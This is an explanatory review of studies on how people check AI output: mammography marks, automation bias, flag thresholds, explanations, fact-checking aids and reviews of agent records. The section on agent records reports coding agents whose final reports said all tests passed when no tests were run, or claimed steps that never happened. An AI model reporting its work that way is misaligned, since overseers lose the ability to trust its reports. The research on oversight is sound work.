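An older mammography trial may be a real example of an average that hides harm to experts. Paul Taylor and colleagues asked 50 professionals (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) to read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Each person read every case twice, at least a week apart, once with the software's marks and once without. The marks had no significant average effect on cancers detected or false alarms, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between stronger and weaker readers.

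Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed these data. They defined the difficulty of each cancer, d, as the share of readers who missed it without the marks. They measured each reader's skill, s, by Youden's index without the marks, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. They then fitted two statistical models that estimated a reader's chance of catching a cancer from d and s, one for reading with the marks and one for reading without them. The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two:

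effect(d, s) = p(with marks) − p(without marks)

The researchers plotted this effect for all combinations of skill and difficulty and found benefit in some areas of the plot and harm in others. Based on the plot, they split the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then compared the actual decisions in the resulting groups.

| Readers | Cancers | Change in hit rate with the marks | 95% confidence interval |
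|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | +0.016 | +0.003 to +0.028 |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 difficult | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

With the software, each of the 44 caught, on average, fewer than one extra cancer among the 45 easier ones, while each of the six missed about two more of the 15 difficult ones. If these effects are real, they contradict the no-harm version of the claim, even though the software showed no average effect.

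The software marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so it gave the best readers little help where they needed it. These readers may also have taken a missing mark as reassurance. But Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect either among the cancers the software had marked correctly or among those it had not, so this explanation is unproven.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest. The confidence intervals don't account for that choice, so they make the results look more certain than they are. The loss was also measured on just six readers and 15 cancers, and amounts to about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90. The reanalysis covered only hits, so it doesn't show whether the six readers' false alarms fell as well.

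Luck could also explain much of the loss. The researchers identified the six best readers from their results without the marks, so some of them had probably been lucky in that session and would tend to do worse in the other session even if the marks had no effect. Without the marks, the six caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers caught 29%. A fall of 14.5 points takes the six to about 26%, close to what we would expect if their whole advantage on these cancers had been luck. Povyakalo and colleagues think this bias is unlikely because skill was not significantly correlated with hit rate, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08).

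The software is also more than 20 years old, so the reanalysis is a good reason to test for harm to experts but weak evidence that today's flags cause it. The experiment by Taib and colleagues is more relevant to current systems, although it tested only ten readers.

### Gains by experience in recent studies

Reviews of newer medical AI suggest that experts often benefit too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. AI assistance improved performance by a similar amount for experts and non-experts in nine studies, by more for experts in two and by more for non-experts in six. These counts don't account for the size of the effects. The studies also cover many kinds of AI advice, including suggested diagnoses, and only two took place in real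 clinical practice.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) combined results from studies of cancer imaging. The table shows its estimates by readers' years of experience, along with d′ calculated from those estimates.

| Experience | Hit rate, without → with AI | False-alarm rate, without → with AI | d′, without → with AI |
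|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% → 77% | 12% → 9% | 1.48 → 2.08 |
| 5–9 years | 63% → 77% | 21% → 11% | 1.14 → 1.97 |
| 10 years or more | 77% → 85% | 12% → 7% | 1.91 → 2.51 |

With AI, the hit rate rose by almost twice as many percentage points for the least experienced readers as for the most experienced, but d′, a measure of discrimination, rose by 0.60 in both groups. Novices' apparent advantage may therefore partly come from using hit rate as the measure, because the same improvement in discrimination adds fewer percentage points when the hit rate is already high. The estimates are also imprecise. They combine different cancers, scans and AI tools, some studies had only one reader in a group, and the confidence intervals with and without AI overlap.

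In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI raised the hit rate of junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6% and of senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' rate rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, but this change was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6.

*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reports the largest gains among less experienced readers. Specialists gained less, mainly in detecting subtle injuries, consistency and sometimes speed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung-nodule detection, found gains of 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more,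 because only one study reported results for senior readers and studies defined "junior" differently.

Years of experience are also a poor measure of expertise. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists using an AI system in practice. The generalists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11. According to the vendor's account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the generalists' detection rate rose with the system from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the specialists' rate with the system. Sorting these radiologists by years of experience alone would have put many of those with the most to gain in the "expert" group.

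### Wrong suggestions at every level of experience

Averages like these also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

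| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This result compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often, and a suggested rating probably influences readers more than a mark that only shows them where to look.

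Kim and colleagues studied flags of this kind on brain scans. Nine radiologists rated blood vessels that the software had wrongly flagged as aneurysms. Without the flags, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 63% of their ratings that no aneurysm was present, but with the flags this fell to 23%. For the three very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% with or without the flags. The flags raised the inexperienced radiologists' hit rate from 69% to 100%, but also raised their false-alarm rate from 19% to 34%. The researchers had selected scans on which the software had found an aneurysm or raised a false alarm, so the study provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software fails to flag.

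Missing flags may be more dangerous for experts than false ones, because experts can use their own knowledge to reject a false flag but have no reason to look again where a flag is missing. Taib and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it, but they missed more of the unflagged cancers. The system showed a suspicion score with each flag, and low scores may have reassured readers about places that had worried them before. Or the AI may have made them less willing to call patients back in general.

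### An unaided first look

One way to protect experts is to hide the flags, as with the checklist, until they have made their own judgement. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends this as the easiest way to avoid being swayed by the AI's answer.

Telling reviewers to look before they see the flags may not be enough. Readers in Taylor and colleagues' trial were told to examine the films before looking at the software's marks, yet the software may still have harmed the best readers. An interface could instead hide the flags until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It could also require a reason for withdrawing a suspicion after seeing that there is no flag. These measures would make reviewers less likely to dismiss errors they had noticed, but reviewers might still search less carefully because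 they know the flags are coming.

Direct evidence for having reviewers make their own assessment before seeing the AI's is mixed. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians and AI together performed better when the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation first. Making an initial assessment without the AI also takes time.

### Adjustable thresholds

Most flagging tools calculate a score and show a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold in the earlier example flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the right ones. The number of flags falls from 116 to about 45, and more than a third of them mark real errors. But unflagged errors double from two to four.

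*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two thresholds for flagging abnormalities on chest X-rays from 375 patients. Three residents and three board-certified radiologists read each X-ray without flags and then with them, and repeated this a month later with the other threshold. For lung opacities, such as nodules, the residents' hit rate improved with both thresholds, and their false-alarm rate did not change significantly. The board-certified radiologists' hit rate improved significantly only with the stricter threshold, and their false-alarm rate rose with both. For fluid around the lungs, flags reduced the board-certified radiologists' false alarms at both thresholds.

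These results suggest that experts may do better with fewer flags, at least for some findings, but three experts are too few to be sure. The experts had already read each X-ray without flags, so an unaided first look does not prevent all harm from flags.

Taib and colleagues' findings suggest a looser threshold. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to prioritise avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false flags. They add that this should not increase the number of flags, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no flags to 34 seconds for those with four or more. But lowering a given tool's threshold to miss fewer errors will usually produce more flags, so achieving both aims requires a better tool.

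A hospital could give specialists and administrators different thresholds, just as a layered interface gives them different amounts of guidance. Tomiyama and colleagues note that freely adjustable thresholds in medical devices could create regulatory problems, because developers have to validate performance under controlled conditions. A few tested settings would be easier to approve than a slider. The trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 UK sites showed that even a fixed threshold may need local adjustment.

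### Stating what the tool cannot detect

Reviewers may use a tool without noticing what it misses. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, ten of the readers who saw the program's marks completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, but it had missed about twice that proportion.

An interface could list these blind spots. Glinkowski and colleagues found that fracture software performs well on hips and limbs but is less reliable on the spine, so a tool could state that the absence of a flag on a spinal X-ray is weak evidence that there is no fracture. In the hospital's draft, the interface could show which passages the tool has checked without finding a problem and which it cannot check. If the tool compares doses with a reference table but cannot read charts, the misread chart would be labeled "not checked"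 instead of looking the same as a verified dose.

A general warning may not work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. A label on a specific passage gives the reviewer something more definite to do, but there seems to be no direct test of whether such labels help experts catch unflagged errors. A trial could give specialists the same flags with and without the "not checked" labels and plant errors in unflagged passages, both checked and unchecked. It would need to count missed errors in the "checked" passages separately, because the labels could make reviewers trust those passages too much.

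## Explanations compared with raw evidence

A flag shows a reviewer where an error might be, while an explanation gives reasons for the AI system's answer. The explanation for a 10 mg dose in a hospital's draft might be that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and this patient's kidneys are weak. Raw evidence is the material behind an answer without the system's conclusion, such as the row of a dosing guideline that gives the limit.

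An explanation can make an answer easier to check or only more convincing. If it makes checking easier, reviewers get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes the answer more convincing, they accept more right answers but also more wrong ones.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. A line drawn from the entrance to the exit lets anyone confirm this in seconds. Highlighted text can work equally well for a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence answers it and comes from a trusted source. But if the system says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise, the reader still doesn't know whether the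 review goes on to call the film terrible.

Even a good check may prove a claim when it passes but not disprove it when it fails. A valid path proves the maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove there is none. A check may also cover only part of the question. The guideline row can show that a dose is below the limit, but not that the drug is right for the patient.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from published studies to see when people with AI explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three tasks, people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the count illustrates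 their argument that explanations help when they allow verification, but doesn't test it independently.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) adds the effort of checking to this argument. A reviewer can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort but risks error. If checking takes about as much effort as the task, many people will skip it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

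In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, and reduced it more when they were easier to read. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

The same explanation can therefore help some reviewers more than others. Suppose the specialist can judge a dose from memory in ten seconds, while the administrator would need half an hour to research it. A link to the guideline row, which takes a minute to read, saves the administrator 29 minutes but saves the specialist no time. For a rare drug that the specialist would also have to look up, the link saves them both time. The argument about how the drug leaves the body is less useful to the administrator, who doesn't know enough to check it and can only trust or ignore it. Fok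 and Weld also argue that verification requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a correct solution.

If both reviewers can check an explanation, both should benefit. Let a be the share of answers that the AI gets right and h the share that the reviewer gets right alone. A reviewer who recognises every right answer and redoes the others will have an accuracy of:

a + (1 − a) × h

This assumes that the reviewer does as well on the answers the AI got wrong as on the rest. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the same two people would reach 94% and 85%. Both reviewers gain, as the strong version of the claim requires, and the weaker one gains more.

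### The same heatmaps for factory workers and non-experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers, who averaged 14 years' experience, each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw an AI system's quality score for each board. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas the system flagged as possible defects. The researchers then repeated the experiment with non-experts recruited online.

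The table shows, in percentage points, how much better people did with the heatmaps than with the score alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of sound boards accepted. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Balanced accuracy | Defects caught | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | +7.7 | +11.0 | 4.3 |
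| Online non-experts | +6.3 | +11.3 | 1.2 |

The workers caught 93% of defects with the heatmaps and 82% without them, and took about five seconds per image either way. The two groups' gains in balanced accuracy differ by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so there is no clear evidence that either group gained more.

This is good evidence that the same explanation can improve error detection for both experts and non-experts. However, Senoner and colleagues modelled the heatmap interface on the factory's own inspection system and only later tried it on other people. The experiment therefore shows that a tool made for experts can help non-experts, not that a tool made for non-experts will help experts.

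The heatmap makes checking easier, which helps to explain the result. Much like a flag, it marks the place where a component is missing, and almost anyone can then see the gap.

In a second experiment with a harder task, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kinds of aid. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% by reducing the false alarm rate from about 32% to 23%. The radiologists caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps.

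Among the experts, heatmaps raised the share of wrong AI scores that factory workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%, but radiologists overruled 57.7% without heatmaps and 50.8% with them. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five images in each experiment, so these percentages are weak evidence about wrong scores in general.

### X-ray advice that was always correct

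*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. Both groups received a suggested diagnosis for each of eight patients. For half of the patients, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray showed what the diagnosis was based on.

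With the arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Radiologists may have had little room to improve, because they were already right in about 90% of cases. In the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them substantially too.

However, every suggestion was correct, so "accuracy" meant agreeing with the advice. Arrows that persuaded doctors to accept anything would have produced the same result. The experiment measured how often doctors rejected correct advice (false alarms), but not how often they caught wrong advice (hits).

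The later experiment, which tested arrows, did not directly measure how doctors respond to wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues with the same patients included wrong advice without arrows, and doctors often failed to reject it. Doctors in the two experiments followed correct advice without arrows about equally often, so the researchers infer that those in the later one would also have followed wrong advice. It is unknown whether arrows would have made them more or less likely to do so.

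### Explanations that did not expose wrong advice

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of wrong advice in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Participants played recruiters, comparing 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria and deciding whether each applicant was suitable. Most received AI advice, which was correct for three in four CVs. In three experiments with 791 students, some of those who received advice also received an explanation. Two used heatmaps that coloured the words the system rated as important, and the third used bar charts that showed how well the applicant met each criterion.

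The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three. Participants judged about 74% of CVs correctly with explained advice and 73% with unexplained advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 61–63%, compared with 71–73% for people who received no advice. Removing the time limit didn't make heatmaps more useful. The bar charts made participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, without improving them.

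This fits the argument about the effort of verification. To check whether a highlighted phrase or a green bar was justified, a participant had to compare the CV with the criteria, which was the original task.

The experiments provide less evidence about experts. Cecil and colleagues tested 242 human resources employees, but only with unexplained advice. Without advice, these employees judged 68.2% of the CVs correctly, the same as students in an identical experiment, and wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The employees had an average of only three years' experience, which apparently gave them no advantage at this task.

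### Search results, quotations and verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separated evidence from explanation more carefully than these studies did. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, which is close to what the hospital's reviewers do. The raters came from an online panel that the researchers had filtered for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

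An AI fact-checker had already examined each sentence. It divided the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what these implied for each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers set up ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the last saw two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was not.

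The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time, so agreeing with it was a poor strategy. For d′ in the table, a hit means disagreeing with the fact-checker when its verdict was wrong, and a false alarm means disagreeing when its verdict was right. The d′ values and the 45% figure are calculated from the published results.

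| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% | 1.18 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% | about 0.95 |

Search results with quotations helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts helped them more when it was right but hurt them badly when it was wrong. Raters who saw everything agreed with the fact-checker much more often, but were only slightly better than unaided raters at telling when it was right.

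Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when participants saw the full output, with or without a confidence score, and when they saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. A verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but the effect was not significant. Neither search results without selected quotations nor the opposing outputs made a difference. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences.

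Even this evidence was not completely raw, because the AI had chosen the quotations. They were word for word, but a system could still mislead a reviewer by leaving out sources that contradict it. All the aids also slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them most.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The maze solvers, by contrast, relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. One possible reason is that a maze solver can see where a path hits a wall, while a rater may not see what is wrong with a well-written argument.

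### What changed when the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without help, they judged 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences in the test set correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output with a confidence score now lowered overall accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

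This resembles the expertise reversal effect. Evidence helped the less practised raters and did not detectably affect the more practised ones, which is consistent with the no-harm version of the claim. The full explanation contradicts that version because it harmed the raters who were better at the task. With about 470 people in each condition, these results are more reliable than results from most studies that compare skill levels. Experienced Minecraft players were also slower with explanations.

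Practised online raters are still not experts in the subjects of the sentences. The researchers also did not assign practice at random, so raters who returned may have been more able or more motivated from the start. The fact-checker used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which current models far surpass. A better model would give fewer wrong verdicts, but it might give more persuasive reasons for the wrong ones.

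### Whether non-experts can use bare evidence

Quotations helped the less practised raters in the DeepMind study, who were non-experts, but this evidence was easy to use. In an example from the paper, the claim is that strawberries contain a significant share of a person's daily vitamin C requirement. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. A non-expert can compare the two numbers. A plot of how fast a drug leaves the blood would equally be evidence for the hospital's dose, but the administrator could not interpret it.

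In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) show how much familiarity matters. They asked 96 English speakers to judge whether an AI system had correctly identified handwritten digits. Some digits were Arabic numerals, and others were in Kannada, an Indian script the researchers expected participants not to know. Participants saw a standard version of each numeral before they began. For every digit, the interface showed three similar examples from the system's training data.

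Participants recognised 77% of the system's errors with familiar numerals but only 43% with Kannada ones. They accepted almost all correct answers for familiar numerals and 90% for Kannada. Bare examples were therefore much less useful to people who didn't know how far a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Participants spent about as long on errors in both scripts and trusted the system equally, which suggests they didn't notice the problem.

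The same people were experts with one script and non-experts with the other, so differences in age or general ability can't explain the result. However, everyone saw the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped with either script. Even without them, the Kannada digits would probably have been harder to judge than the familiar ones.

Non-experts may need some background knowledge along with the evidence. Ford and Keane describe a study by Dikmen and Burns (2022) in which non-experts made investments with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice. This background explained how to judge an investment but did not recommend one.

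For the hospital's draft, the interface could show the patient's kidney function next to the guideline row and add a sentence on how to read it: "Find the row that matches the patient's kidney function and compare the daily limit with the dose." The administrator needs that sentence, and the specialist can skip it with almost no loss of time. The AI's argument for the dose, like flags and checklists, could stay hidden until the reviewer has made a judgement. The same choice arises when a reviewer checking an AI agent's actions can read either a summary or the original record.

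The interface should also show evidence against the AI's answer. If the guideline has a lower limit for patients over 75, an excerpt that omits this exception could mislead the administrator, who has no reason to look for it. The specialist might remember the exception but could miss it if the excerpt looks complete.

### Teachers correcting an AI's grades

Reviewers may not correct an error even when the evidence is easy to read. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, all marked as correct or incorrect, with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was either too harsh (four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from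 either a colleague or an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

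This is a problem for a simple version of the cost argument, because checking took almost no effort. The teachers only had to count the correct answers and multiply by two. But they also had little reason to be careful, since no real student was affected and the only incentive was a €0.50 charity donation per completed survey. In the harsh case, differences in teachers' ratings of the grader's ability could explain most of the label's effect. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade.

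The experiment also included no correct grades, so it doesn't show whether teachers who made larger corrections would also have changed grades that were already fair.

Years of teaching experience did not significantly change the effect of the AI label. In the harsh case, the label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but no significant effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary of the research, presents the first three groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap.

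## Records of what an AI agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Reviewers can check both its final answer and how it got there. Suppose an agent wrote the hospital's draft. It searched for guidelines, opened a dosing table, copied a limit, converted the units and wrote the paragraph. If it copied the limit for healthy kidneys, the dose may look plausible in the draft, but a record of these steps would show which row it used.

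The reviewer of an agent's work typically sees the agent's plan, a list of its actions with short reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and the final answer.

### Long records and short summaries

A full record is often too long to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several participants said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning agents displayed because it took too much time or contained too much information.

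Agents' summaries leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

Many of these omissions are harmless, since nobody needs to read about every file an agent opened. But one report stated that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run, and another stated that changes had been sent to a shared server when the log contained no such step. It is unclear how common such claims are, because the AI model that the researchers used to count them often gave different results from a check by hand.

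When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actual work. A reviewer who compares only the plan and the report may therefore find that they match, even though the agent did something else. As with simplified text, a reviewer can't find a faulty step that the summary omits.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of presenting these records. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

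In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once with the standard record. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. These results reflect the work of both the person and the agent, so they don't show exactly how often people overlooked an error. One participant noticed a mistake in the appetiser task and considered it acceptable.

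The second study tested three shorter presentations, with the full record still available:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design gave a short written account of the answer and the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with ticks for those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest passes.

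| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each design came with its own three questions, so the differences may be due to the questions. Participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that an agent looked up a ticket price without showing that it read the wrong one. Some participants found the specification hard to relate to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other designs.

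The final interface therefore linked the specification to the full record, so that selecting a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the standard record for four answers and the new interface for the other four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard record | New interface |
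|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With the new interface, people rejected wrong answers faster (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were much more confident that the answer was right (g = 0.85).

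All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for time includes no difference, and the one for confidence starts at 0.01. The confidence result is also based on just 11 missed errors with each interface.

Still, the new interface did not help participants catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because they raised fewer false alarms. With the standard record, participants were less confident when they accepted wrong answers than when they accepted right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally confident. A hospital that sent only low-confidence reviews to a second reviewer would therefore miss more errors with the new interface.

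The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The ticks were therefore verdicts rather than evidence, like the AI verdicts that misled raters in the fact-checking experiment. But participants could browse the web freely and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

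### Errors that a diagram reveals

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks in a chat window that showed the output and a checklist of the agent's progress. In some sessions they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and the data passing between them. They correctly judged that the task had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

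The study compared the graph with a chat window that did not include a full record, a weaker baseline than the Microsoft studies used. Every task contained an error, so the study did not measure false alarms.

The graph helped most when the error affected the structure of the work. In one task, the agent's instructions didn't mention that non-fiction books belonged on a third spreadsheet. The graph had no branch for that sheet, and all five people who saw it recognised the failure, compared with four of six without it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a location in Europe. Nothing in the graph's structure looked wrong, and three of six people recognised the failure, compared with two of six without it. In the hospital, a graph could show that the agent never opened the patient's kidney results, but not that it misread them.

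Participants did best when they compared sources, such as the instructions and the output. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they looked at the output alone. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so prompting everyone to do so may not work as well.

### Code that looked fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and error detection in 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. A defect counted as resolved if the participant fixed it before submitting the code.

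Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for one that ignored refunds. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 for every task. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they added only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. Finding the refund error took a more specific test, such as entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

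Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it did not make up for a lack of programming skill. The rates count resolved defects but not false alarms. Everyone used the same interface, so the experiment can't show which design would have helped.

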